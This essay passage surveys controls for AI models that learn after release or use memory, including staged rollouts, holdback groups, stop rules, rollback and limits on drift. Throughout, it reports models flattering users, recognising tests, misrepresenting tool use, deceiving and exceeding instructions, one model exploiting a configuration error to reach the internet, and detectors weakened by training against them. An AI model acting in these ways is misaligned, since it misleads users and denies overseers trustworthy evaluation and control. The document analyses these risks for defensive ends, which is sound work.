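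Detecting a smaller effect takes more test questions. In Meta's test, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time without a profile. To make a rise of 7 points from that base twice as large as its standard error, a company would need roughly 300 questions, each answered with and without the profile. For a rise of 45 points from a base of 30%, it would need eight. Few people ask 300 suitable questions in a year, but the company can run stored test questions with a user's memory attached, without involving the user. It could do this for a random sample of users, and more often for those with the longest histories.

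A difference between the answers with and without memory isn't necessarily a fault, and the model without memory isn't a standard of honesty, since GPT 4.1 Mini excused the user in 73% of the conflicts even with no context. The comparison can only show what memory adds. Outsiders would also find the comparison hard to run on commercial chatbots. Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because companies didn't offer their memory features through the API, and it was unclear how those features turned conversations into context.

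### Who should decide

The argument against such limits is that these assistants are meant to adapt to their users. In Engram's launch announcement, carried by Venture Capital Access Online, Biderman complains that how people use their AI today has almost no effect on how good it becomes. Gwern's *Guardian Angels* goes further and proposes models that emulate a user's values and preferences as closely as possible, partly to protect that person against other powerful AI systems. A cap on how far an assistant may differ from the common version would defeat that purpose. It would also let the company decide how far an assistant may take its user's side, and there is no obvious reason to favor the company's default opinions over an adult user's own.

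This argument is persuasive about values but much less so about mistakes. Someone who wants an assistant to share their priorities isn't asking it to confirm their errors about medicine. An assistant that knew its user cared about honesty would have more reason to point out when the user was misleading a friend.

Leaving the decision to users also assumes they know there is one to make. The evidence that they don't is thin, since it rests mainly on ten-minute conversations and a debatable measure, but it indicates that users grow more confident without growing more accurate. The students' ratings suggest a remedy, which is to occasionally show users a second answer written without the memory. Users could then compare the two answers and would still be free to keep the assistant they have. When the students compared political explanations written with and without their history, they rated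 the two differently about half the time, though some of that is chance because a model rarely gives the same answer twice.

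## Staged release, holdback groups and rollback

A company has more control over a new checkpoint than over an assistant's memory of one user. It can test the checkpoint before anyone uses it, release it to a few people first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Internet companies have long done this with ordinary software. It is harder with models that learn from users. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) gives two reasons: users' behaviour may shift while the company compares two versions, and the shift that prompted an update may also have corrupted that update.

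A cautious company would apply the controls below in roughly this order.

| Control | Input | Decision rule | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests | Stored prompts | Block the release if a score falls below its threshold | Faults that someone has written a test for | Faults nobody expected |
| Shadow running | Real requests, answered out of users' sight | Hold the release if faults become more common | New faults in ordinary use | Users' reactions |
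| Small release | A few randomly chosen users and a control group | Continue only if the data rule out a serious loss | Sudden, common faults | Rare or slow harm, and harm that users enjoy |
| Stepwise widening | A growing share of users | Widen while the possible damage stays within a limit | Rarer faults | Slow harm |
| Holdback group | Users who stay on an old version for months | Investigate if users of the current version do worse | Slow and cumulative harm | Harm that reaches both groups |
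| Automatic stop | Hourly measurements | Stop when a change is too large to be chance | Fast faults, at any hour | Anything the company doesn't measure |
| Rollback | A stored earlier version | Restore it once a fault outweighs the update's benefits | Nothing by itself, but it ends the exposure | Damage already done |

### Required tests

A required test becomes weaker the more often a company tries to pass it. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of bad versions, and a flawed training method keeps producing them. The chance that at least one of the first fourteen passes is 51%, and a company that makes a new version every five hours produces fourteen in three days. After a failure, the company should find the cause before submitting another version.

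Models can also recognise tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified about 99% or more of the transcripts from every kind of test, often because they looked like exam questions, and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to behave differently in it, but doesn't mean that it will.

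### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version answers copies of real requests, and the company studies the answers without showing them to users. OpenAI uses a similar method called deployment simulation. Staff take conversations that people had with an earlier ChatGPT model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method as an addition to the company's pre-release safety review.

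Williams, who also led the experiments with simulated users, and colleagues tested these forecasts on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation was weaker at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change did about as well overall, because many rates barely moved.

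The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they have since removed some of those differences.

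Rare failures are harder to catch, since one that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a simulation of one million. The method also generates only the next reply, so it can't show how a user and a model would influence each other over weeks. Shadow running can't provide user feedback for a model like Cursor's Tab, because users never see the replies. It is much better suited to catching a fault like the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update. If OpenAI had checked simulated replies for flattery, it would probably have seen the increase before any user did.

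The GPT-5 data also show that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt or in what people asked about may explain part of this. A company that compares this week's new version with last week's old one can therefore easily credit or blame the model for a difference that something else caused.

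### Release to a small share of users

A randomised release avoids that mistake because both versions face the same week. The question is then how many users it takes to notice a problem. A common rule of thumb is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²,

where n is the number of users in each group, p the usual rate of some bad outcome and δ the change the company wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 10% of users normally get a harmful answer and the new version raises that to 11%, the company needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.0001, or 14,400 users per group. Halving the change to be detected quadruples the number of users.

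Suppose the whole increase happens among 2% of users, whose rate jumps from 10% to 60% while everyone else's stays the same. The average still rises by one point, so a company looking only at the average still needs 14,400 users per group. If it analyses that 2% separately, the change is 50 points and about 15 of them per group are enough. This calculation uses the midpoint of the two rates, 35%, for p because the jump is so large, and the rule is only rough with so few people. A random sample of 750 users contains about 15 of the affected users, so the separate analysis requires about a twentieth as many users per group.

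The company has to know which users to look at. It could check many groups at once, such as people who use the chatbot late at night or who ask mostly about relationships. Checking a hundred groups at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false alarms even if the new version were harmless. Dividing the threshold by a hundred corrects for this but raises the requirement from 15 people to about 34, or 1,700 users per group in all, which is still far fewer than 14,400. The main difficulty is therefore thinking of the right groups and holding the information needed to identify them, which may be sensitive.

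Many companies use a weaker release rule than they may realise. Cursor, for example, releases a Composer checkpoint if its tests find nothing significantly worse. A smaller test is easier to pass under this kind of rule. With 1,000 users per group, a version that raises the rate of harm from 10% to 11% would pass about 89% of the time. A better rule is to release a version only when the data exclude an increase above a stated margin. Excluding an increase of one percentage point takes about 14,400 users per group, so a company that has tested on fewer has to wait before releasing.

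Randomisation also can't correct a corrupted measurement. If an organised group floods a service with ratings, the next version will learn from them, and the same group will then rate that version highly in the A/B test.

### Widening in steps

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that exposes a new feature to a growing share of users. In its example, the share goes from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% over five days. At every stage before the last, a control group of the same size keeps the old feature. Zhao, Liu and Deb point out that a staged rollout is still needed after an A/B test, because a feature tested in a couple of cities may fail in others.

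Larger stages can reveal rarer harms. On a service with a million users, a 1% release reaches 10,000 people. If the new version seriously harms one user in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that none of those 10,000 is affected. At 50%, the company should expect about five cases, which makes the problem easier to detect but means more users are harmed.

A company can expand a release according to a limit on total harm instead of a fixed schedule. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a limit on how many users may fail to book a trip because of the new feature. If the limit is 1,000 people, the company may expose only 20,000 users while the data can't rule out a fault that affects 5% of users, and 100,000 once the data rule out anything above 1%. The researchers' actual method expands the release as long as the probability of exceeding the limit stays below a set level, such as 10%.

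They tested this by adding an artificial fault to real Uber data 200 times. The system exceeded the budget in 12% of the runs and found the fault after 44 hours on average. The slower of two fixed schedules also exceeded the budget in 12% of the runs but took 58 hours on average to find the fault, while the faster one exceeded the budget in 22%. The budget seems a better exposure limit than a fixed percentage, because it lets a harmless update through quickly and slows the release when the evidence is poor. Someone still has to decide what counts as one harmed user, which is much easier for a failed booking than for bad advice.

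### Why delayed harm sets a speed limit

Even 44 hours is too long for Composer's fastest schedule, because nearly nine versions would go out in that time. About 67 would go out in the two weeks that a slower harm might take to appear. Testing on more users doesn't shorten the wait. Even if a company kept a separate group of 14,400 users on each version for two weeks, which would take about a million users, 67 later versions could cause the same harm by the time it appeared in the first group.

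The company therefore has to limit how much harm can build up while it waits. Suppose it can accept a rise of at most 5 percentage points in some bad outcome. If 67 versions may follow one another before the harm appears, each can add only about 0.07 points. Even if the company had an early sign that predicted the harm perfectly, it would need about 2.6 million users per group to detect a change that small. With daily releases, 14 versions fit into the two weeks, each can add about 0.36 points, and the test needs roughly 110,000 users per group. With one release every two weeks, it needs about 700 users per group.

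This calculation assumes the worst case, in which every update pushes in the same direction. If the effects partly cancel, the limit could be looser. But a company that wants to release every five hours needs some reason to think they cancel, or a way to predict slow effects from fast measurements.

### Google's experiments on advertising

The best-known attempt to predict slow effects is *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), from Google's search advertising team. It studies how the ads people see today affect their willingness to click on ads later. Running an A/B test for longer didn't work, because the immediate effect of showing more ads was much larger than the slow change in users' behaviour and varied with the season and with other updates to the system.

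One solution was to show both groups the same ads after the test ended, so any remaining difference had to come from what they had seen before. To measure this during the test, the team added a second group that saw the new ads but contained different people each day, who had almost always seen the old ads until then. The long-running group and the changing group saw the same ads on any given day, so a difference in their clicking showed how far the long-running group's habits had shifted.

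A study usually took about three months. After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads they had been shown. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the research paper on the same work, measures quality by an ad's relevance and by the page it leads to. According to the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), showing more ads backfired because the extra ads were worse, so people gradually looked at ads less and clicked on fewer.

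Suppose, as an invented example, that extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once but eventually make people click 8% less, with half of that decline occurring in the first month. After one week, clicking has fallen by only about 1.2%, so revenue is up 3.7%, and a company relying on a one-week A/B test would keep the extra ads. In the long run, they would reduce revenue by 3.4%.

Google acted on its results by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited users and the business. In 2011, Google had also changed how it ranked ads to put more weight on whether people were satisfied after clicking.

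The results also let the team predict long-term effects from quick measurements of ad quality, so it didn't need a three-month study for every change. A chatbot company might avoid the same delay by running a few long studies to learn which early signs predict regret or dependence, then checking those signs at every release. It could also copy the final step of Google's design by giving two groups different assistants for three months, then giving both the same one and seeing which group relies on it more.

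This approach is likely to work less well for chatbots. Google's predictions worked for changes to the number and quality of ads but were much harder to make for changes to the page's design, and each three-month study supplied only one data point. Google also had a financial reason to care about the slow effect, because annoyed users clicked less, whereas someone who becomes dependent on a flattering chatbot may use it more. Once a company trains its models to score well on an early sign, that sign may also stop predicting the slow effect.

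### Holdback groups and slow decline

A holdback group stays on an old version for months so that the company can measure the combined effect of its later changes. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis says that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps some users out of all of them for this purpose. One such group, a random 0.5% of users, has seen no ads since 2013. Nine years later, researchers used this group, which Collis describes finding by chance, to compare how much people valued Facebook with and without ads, and found no significant difference. Researchers can use a holdback group to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the company created it, which is especially useful for unexpected traits like the goblins in OpenAI's models.

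The main reason to keep one is that a series of successful tests can hide a steady decline. Suppose each of twenty updates raises the rate of harmful answers by 0.25 points, starting from 10%, and the company tests each one against the previous version with 14,400 users per group. Its chance of detecting any single rise is about 10%. It will therefore stop about two of the twenty updates and release the other eighteen, and the rate will climb to about 14.5%. Two alarms in twenty tests wouldn't look especially suspicious, either, since even harmless updates would produce one about half the time the company ran such a series. (Medicine has the same problem when each new treatment only has to be not much worse than the last.)

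Comparing the latest version with the one from before the first update reveals the decline. Detecting a difference of 4.5 points takes only about 850 users per group, less than a fifteenth of the number the company used in each test that missed the decline. A company should therefore compare each new version with the previous one, which helps it find the cause of a sudden fault, and also with a fixed older version, which shows how much change has accumulated. On a service with ten million users, a holdback group of 0.5% would contain 50,000 people, enough to detect a change of about half a point from a base of 10%.

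Members of a holdback group don't get improvements, and the company has to keep the old version running for them. The company should still give them urgent safety fixes, although these change the old version slightly. If members get frustrated and leave, those who stay may no longer resemble other users. An old music recommender also falls behind on new songs, so the gap between the holdback group and other users no longer measures drift. Replacing the group every six months or so would help, if the old and new groups overlap long enough for the company to connect their results.

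Some effects of a new version also reach the holdback group. If a chatbot changes how people write on the internet, users of the old version will read that writing too. The company also has to measure the right thing. If it compares only how often people return, a more flattering new model could look better than the one the holdback group uses.

### Automatic stop rules

Stop rules let a computer halt a release without waiting for a meeting, but repeated checks produce false alarms. If a company runs an ordinary 5% significance test every hour for a week, 168 times in all, a harmless update has roughly a 40% chance of triggering an alarm.

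Zhao and colleagues avoid this with a sequential test, which allows for continuous checking by demanding stronger evidence. It stops the release when this range no longer includes zero:

measured difference ± √[ (V(V + τ)/τ) · (−2 ln α + ln((V + τ)/V)) ].

Here V is the variance of the measured difference, α the acceptable rate of false alarms over the whole release and τ a setting based on the size of change the company expects. In the earlier example, with 14,400 users per group, a difference of 0.69 points would be significant in an ordinary test. The sequential test, set to look for a change of about one point, would require a difference of 1.07 points. Zhao and colleagues' approximation implies that the sequential test needs about 23,000 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise, though on average it would detect one after about 14,000. Needing more users seems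 reasonable in exchange for being able to stop at any hour.

The test also has to treat each user's actions as related, because a hundred angry messages from one person aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence. When Zhao and colleagues treated the actions as independent, false alarms exceeded the 5% they had allowed for. Correcting for this kept the false alarm rate below 5%, and in the trials with real data, between 1% and 1.5% of harmless releases triggered an alarm. At 33 releases a week, that would mean one false stop every two to three weeks.

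Most stop rules trigger when a metric gets worse, such as when crashes rise or purchases fall. The flattering GPT-4o update would have passed these rules because usage and ratings went up. A company could have the same system alert a person when engagement rises unusually fast. Most such rises will be good news, but somebody should read some conversations before the release continues.

A stop rule also needs to cover failures in monitoring. If a logging error hides the bad results, a rollout that stops only when an alert fires will reach everyone. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's system for halting its most advanced research models can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also stops the output if the halting system itself becomes unavailable, which is safer than letting the model continue. A consumer product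 probably shouldn't shut down whenever its monitoring fails, but it could at least stop sending the new version to more people.

### Rolling back

To return a chat assistant to an earlier version, a company needs to restore the old system prompt, safety filters, tools and word-choice settings along with the weights, because all of these affect the assistant's behaviour. If the company restores the weights but leaves a system prompt written for the newer model, users get an untested combination. A recommender also needs the user and item entries that were saved at the same time as its network, because an older network may process newer entries incorrectly.

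Storage is a minor obstacle. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving a checkpoint every five hours for a year would use about 350 terabytes, which is affordable for a company that can train such a model.

Uber's engineers can roll back an ordinary feature by turning off a switch in the software, which returns every user to the old code. Replacing a large model takes longer because thousands of machines may have to load the old weights. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. Keeping enough spare machines loaded with the old model to serve everyone would be faster but expensive. If a holdback group is still using an older version, the company at least knows that version runs.

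Finding the right version to restore can take longer than restoring it. If one of 67 recent checkpoints introduced a fault, the company can test the middle one, rule out the half that can't have introduced the fault, and repeat, which takes at most seven tests. These might take an afternoon if the fault shows up on stored prompts. If it appears only after two weeks of use, seven tests in a row would take fourteen weeks, so the company would have to test many checkpoints at once or discard all 67. The search also assumes that a single checkpoint introduced the fault, which isn't true if the decline was gradual.

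Some things don't go back with the model:

- **Logs.** As with OpenAI's goblins, a faulty version's old responses can teach the next model the same fault. A company can prevent this by labelling every record with the checkpoint that produced it and leaving out the bad ones. It may also have to leave out records from later checkpoints that learned from them, and retrain any reward model that did.
- **Memories.** The restored model still reads any notes that the faulty one influenced. If each note carries a date and a version label, the company can delete or recheck those from the affected period.
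- **Users.** People may have quit a job, merged insecure code or started following different accounts. They may also have become attached to the version that is going away, as some did to GPT-4o. For them, the rollback itself is a loss, and a company that expects this should warn people and explain the reason.
- **Published weights.** Once a company lets people download a model, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Releasing the model through its own service first would give it some time to find faults while it can still withdraw them.

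The longer a faulty version is in use, the more there is to clean up, so a fast rollback is worth having even if it can't undo everything. But it isn't a good reason to skip the earlier controls.

### Pinned versions

Developers who build software on a company's model often want the model to stay the same. OpenAI and other companies let them request a dated version by name, which is known as pinning. In 2025, a developer could use a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 or choose a name that always pointed to the version ChatGPT was using. The snapshot kept the same weights through that spring's updates to ChatGPT's model.

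Pinning lets developers, rather than the AI company, decide when to switch to a new version, and they can test it first. It also gives outsiders a fixed model to compare with newer ones. But the protection is temporary, because companies eventually retire old versions, and developers who have skipped a year of small changes then get them all at once. A pinned model also keeps its faults, so anyone who had pinned a flattering version would have missed the fix.

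People who use a chatbot through its app usually can't pin a version, although they are the most likely to ask it for personal advice. Offering every past version to everyone would be expensive. A company could more reasonably offer two, the current one and a well-tested older one with urgent fixes, and let people stay on the older one for six months or a year. Those who chose it wouldn't be a random sample, so they couldn't replace a holdback group. But their use would keep the older version working in case of a rollback, and a sudden rise in their number would suggest that people dislike an update.

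### Holds announced in autumn 2026

OpenAI now requires a safety review each time a model moves to a wider group, from research to employees, and then to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out this process. EconoTimes reports that before public release the company also examines alerts raised during employees' use, and that outside parties test its most capable models.

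In September, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had done poorly on alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jasper Jackson, 2026). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

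The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, argues that developers should have to document why it is safe to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run before they do so.

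These holds were prompted by concerns about deception, security and models acting beyond their instructions, not by user feedback. The staged release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 was not a response to user feedback either. The model went first to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that the government was to approve customers one by one. Such partners might notice a security problem, but they would be a poor sample for testing whether a model flatters lonely people.

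Still, after releasing the flattering GPT-4o update, the company showed with its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra that it will give up a planned release over bad behaviour in tests. It could apply the same review to sycophancy or dependence, at least for major releases. For a model that changes every five hours, people would have to review the training method and its limits instead of each checkpoint.

Jackson welcomes OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

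## Limits on total change for models that keep learning

When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it had test results for a fixed version of the model. If a model keeps learning after release, its test results become a poorer guide to its behaviour as it changes. In 2026 safety researchers proposed several ways to deal with this, most of which limit how much a model may change from a tested version.

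### How test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three ways in which its imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, could change so that its test report is no longer accurate. CodeBot could learn to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It could also start refusing less, because people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, and training on user satisfaction would teach CodeBot to give in. Finally, it could learn to recognise formal, systematic questions as tests and be more careful when answering them. Constant testing might make this worse, because the test conversations could become training data.

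Test results can already go out of date without warning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The Oxford essay suggests that evaluators publish a "validity horizon" with each result, stating how long readers can rely on it.

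### Bounded and readable updates

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts by Subramani and Arike on AI agents that learn on the job, classifies updates by how far they can move a model and whether people can read them. *Bounded* updates can't take a model arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined, while *unbounded* updates can. A cumulative limit makes updates bounded, but a step limit doesn't.

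Updates are readable (the posts call them "legible") if people can see what the system has learned, as they can with a text file of notes. Changes to weights usually aren't readable. An assistant with frozen weights and a page of notes is at the safe end of both scales, while a model that retrains all its weights on each week's work, without any comparison with the original, is at the other end.

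*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post, explains why this matters. Before release, a company can choose training tasks that encourage good behaviour, but afterwards the tasks come from customers, and some will reward bad behaviour, just as billing by the hour can make people less honest about their time. An agent with memory can also save its conclusions about its own goals, which a chatbot without memory would lose when the conversation ended. If many copies share a memory, one copy's conclusions can spread to the rest. If updates are bounded and readable, staff have a chance of noticing such a change and can delete the notes that caused it.

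### Whether models drift into misalignment by default

A limit is more urgent if models tend to go wrong whenever they change. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, examines the "alignment drift hypothesis", which is that an AI system that starts out aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. Under this hypothesis, the drift happens even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour, as long as their tests are fixed and imperfect.

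The argument is based on an analogy with thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room loses its heat because there are far more ways for heat to be spread out than concentrated in the pot. Similarly, if only a few of the possible settings of a model's weights make it aligned, random changes will usually make it less aligned. Developers can counter this by removing misaligned models, but their tests won't detect some misalignment, which will remain after each round and accumulate.

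Clymer and colleagues point out a problem with this argument. A model has to drift into misalignment that stays hidden, since developers would correct anything obvious, and hidden misalignment is also a rare and specific condition. The hypothesis therefore needs three more assumptions:

- Far more settings of the weights produce hidden misalignment than alignment.
- Training can move a model from alignment to hidden misalignment without its performance dropping on the way.
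- After enough training, models tend to end up in whichever condition has more settings, wherever they started.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these assumptions, and they found the indirect evidence mixed. Training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and training a model against a lie detector can make the detector less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that its developers didn't train to be honest or harmless, mostly reasoned in benign ways. In a small experiment, Clymer and colleagues trained two models on neutral instructions and tested whether the models would break the law to gain power or protect themselves. Llama-3-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

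They also simulated 10,000 agents that could each become misaligned at any step, some of them undetectably. They replaced the agents they caught with aligned ones that inherited traits from the current population. The share of aligned agents fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered the share about as much as going from 10 to 100. Drift slowed because the agents that drifted fastest were caught first. When few of the original agents were stable, though, much more hidden misalignment built up before the slowdown.

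A second simulation followed a single model as it trained against a misalignment detector. Each correction made the model more aligned but also made the detector a little less accurate, until the detector missed most misalignment. This did not happen when fooling the detector also made the model worse at its work. Because training against a detector can make it less accurate, a company should keep some of its drift tests out of training.

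Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably either false or too slow to matter. That seems right for hidden misalignment that arises by chance, but a company can have a serious drift problem without that kind of misalignment.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (*SafeAnchor*, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on ordinary material from medicine, then law, then programming. Its score on a mix of refusal, truthfulness and bias tests fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after programming. Further training on finance and science lowered it to 24.9. The model looks more like it lost its safety training than developed new goals, and a simple test would catch this. One reader of Clymer's post similarly argued that damaging a model's later training should mostly return it to how it behaved before that training.

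Rewards can also push a model in a particular direction. Højmark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning naturally leads towards reward-seeking, which pays off under almost any reward. The same reader argued that bad behaviour learned from rewards is the result of training for the wrong goal, not drift. The distinction matters for finding the cause, but a cumulative limit would apply either way.

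### Ways to keep a model near its tested version

The Oxford essay's drift bounds would trigger a new evaluation when a model has changed by a set amount, instead of on a set date. In the earlier example, each update raises the odds of agreeing with a false belief by 22%, starting from 10% agreement. If the company retests whenever the KL divergence from the last tested version passes 0.03, it will test after updates 4, 7 and 10. At one update every five hours, a monthly test would come after 144 updates. But retesting stops the drift only if the pass mark stays fixed. If each version only has to be about as good as the last one tested, the model can pass all three tests while agreement rises to 45% by the tenth update.

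Companies also need to know how much of a measured change is noise. Kaplan recommends first comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. He also found that an average over many traits can miss drift in a few of them. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, deals with this by comparing every update with the starting version and counting the individual cases that got worse. It also repeats the training with a different random seed to separate the effect of the updates from chance.

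A second proposal is to store what a model learns as text that people can edit. Subramani and Arike favour this because a filter can then check what the agent kept. However, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that agents with dedicated memory systems improved less from experience than agents that simply kept their earlier work in context. The earlier work is also text, so this is a weakness of those memory systems rather than of readable learning in general. A more basic difficulty is that a busy agent may write far more notes than anyone can read.

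Developers could also regularly retrain a model on the character they want it to have. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing a small amount of this training daily, before each new version is released. *A list of research directions in character training* describes a method in which a stronger model first demonstrates the behaviour set out in a written constitution. The model in training then learns from its own reflections on the constitution and from conversations about it between two copies of itself.

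Suppose a day of learning from users lowers a model's score on a character test by 2 points, and retraining each night restores a quarter of the total loss so far. The loss then levels off at 6 points. It levels off only for traits that the retraining reaches, which may be fewer than developers hope. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* reports that a trained character weakened when the model worked as an agent instead of chatting. Guo and colleagues used safety examples for a tenth of the training data, but the safety score still fell to 50.9 after five subjects, with little sign of levelling off.

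Gated learning controls what a model may learn from, or when. A company could skip updates on any output that a monitor rejects, though an attacker might evade the monitor by spreading a harmful lesson across many innocent-looking messages. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives another reason to choose examples carefully. It found that the examples producing the largest weight updates did most of the damage to alignment, while those producing moderate updates taught the task with little damage. Capping the size of each update wasn't enough to prevent the harm, which is a further problem for step limits. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends updating a copy offline, testing it on old and new tasks together, and releasing it only if it meets preset criteria.

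Circuit breakers pause learning, or undo some of it, when a warning sign crosses a threshold. Unlike withdrawing a release, pausing can leave users with the version they already have. A chatbot's users would lose little from a week's pause, though a music recommender's users would notice sooner.

Guo and colleagues combined several of these ideas. Their method finds the directions in the weights that matter most for safe behaviour and removes most of each update's movement along them. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below the original, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples. The safety score was 85.2 after three subjects and 81.6 after five. This was far better than without protection, but the score was still falling by about 2 points a subject. Because the trigger measured only refusals, it could miss losses in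 truthfulness or fairness.

### Forecasting where a model will go

Testing every user's version of an assistant after every change would be too expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study trajectories, the paths a system's behaviour takes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system in a sandbox, a controlled environment where each copy goes through many sessions with simulated users, ordinary tasks or deliberate attacks. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning, test each copy and then switch learning back on. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often ordinary use leads to each.

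The sandbox records would also provide training data for a predictive monitor. The monitor would use a system's current state and upcoming experiences to forecast its later behaviour, such as whether its refusal rate will fall below a threshold. The forecasts would also have to include uncertainty estimates, so that staff could pause learning when the forecasts became unreliable.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles. The first is sensitivity to small differences, which also limits weather forecasts. If the gap between two nearly identical assistants doubles every day, a 0.1% error in measuring the starting state grows to 10% in about a week. Measuring that state ten times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only a little over three days.

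The second obstacle is that a learning system may have several stable end states, called attractors. An assistant might become frank with one user and deferential with another, depending on their first few conversations. Sandbox runs can prove that a bad end state exists, but they can't rule one out. If 300 runs all end well, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as 1%, which would be 10,000 people on a service with a million users. That estimate also assumes that the simulated users resemble real ones.

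Nobody knows how common either problem is in practice, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest starting with today's assistants and designing future systems to be easier to forecast. One option is an update rule that makes two copies more alike whenever they have the same experience, so that early differences fade, though the assistant would probably also lose some useful old lessons. Another is to let a system learn only while forecasts stay reliable, then stop it for testing. Companies would have to adopt these measures voluntarily, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect market and reputational pressure to persuade only some of them.

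### The case against a limit

The most far-reaching objection is that some valuable work requires open-ended learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, whose example is inventing a new field, then further fields that build on it, without human help. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but argues that if they can, they will need to keep changing their weights, because no set of notes could replace centuries of new ideas. If he's right, a model whose total change is limited couldn't do some of the research that people most want from AI.

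For products that the public uses, one reasonable reply is that human knowledge also grew over generations, with each one teaching the next. A company could let a research model learn freely in-house, then freeze a snapshot, test it thoroughly and release it. Subramani and Arike think companies may well do this. It would protect the public from untested changes, but the company's own staff would work with a model that could be very different from anything tested.

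Competition is a more immediate problem. Once learning agents are common, developers of open-weight models will probably release some without limits, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its limits. If agents without limits are much better, companies that would prefer to keep theirs may feel forced to drop them. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* warns that agents that learn only through text might lose out in this way.

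The more a limit reduces a model's performance, the stronger this pressure is. In Guo's experiment, the protected model scored 61.4 on its specialist subjects, compared with 62.7 for the unprotected one, and few customers would switch products over that difference. But the experiment covered narrow training on a small model, where there was plenty of room to learn without disturbing safety. A limit that strict might reduce performance much more for an agent that has to learn a whole job. Even if some competitors refuse to comply, a company's limit protects its own users.

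Distance is also a poor measure of harm. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained models on real conversations and found that they followed instructions better without losing other abilities. A strict cap on change could have blocked that improvement. A dangerous change, on the other hand, may not show in a model's answers. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that included subtly harmful examples. Until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to harmful requests and to questions about its own interests looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone. But its internal activity shifted steadily, as did its answers when Kaplan turned off its reasoning. An operator who shortened the reasoning to save money could have brought out the worse answers without changing any weights.

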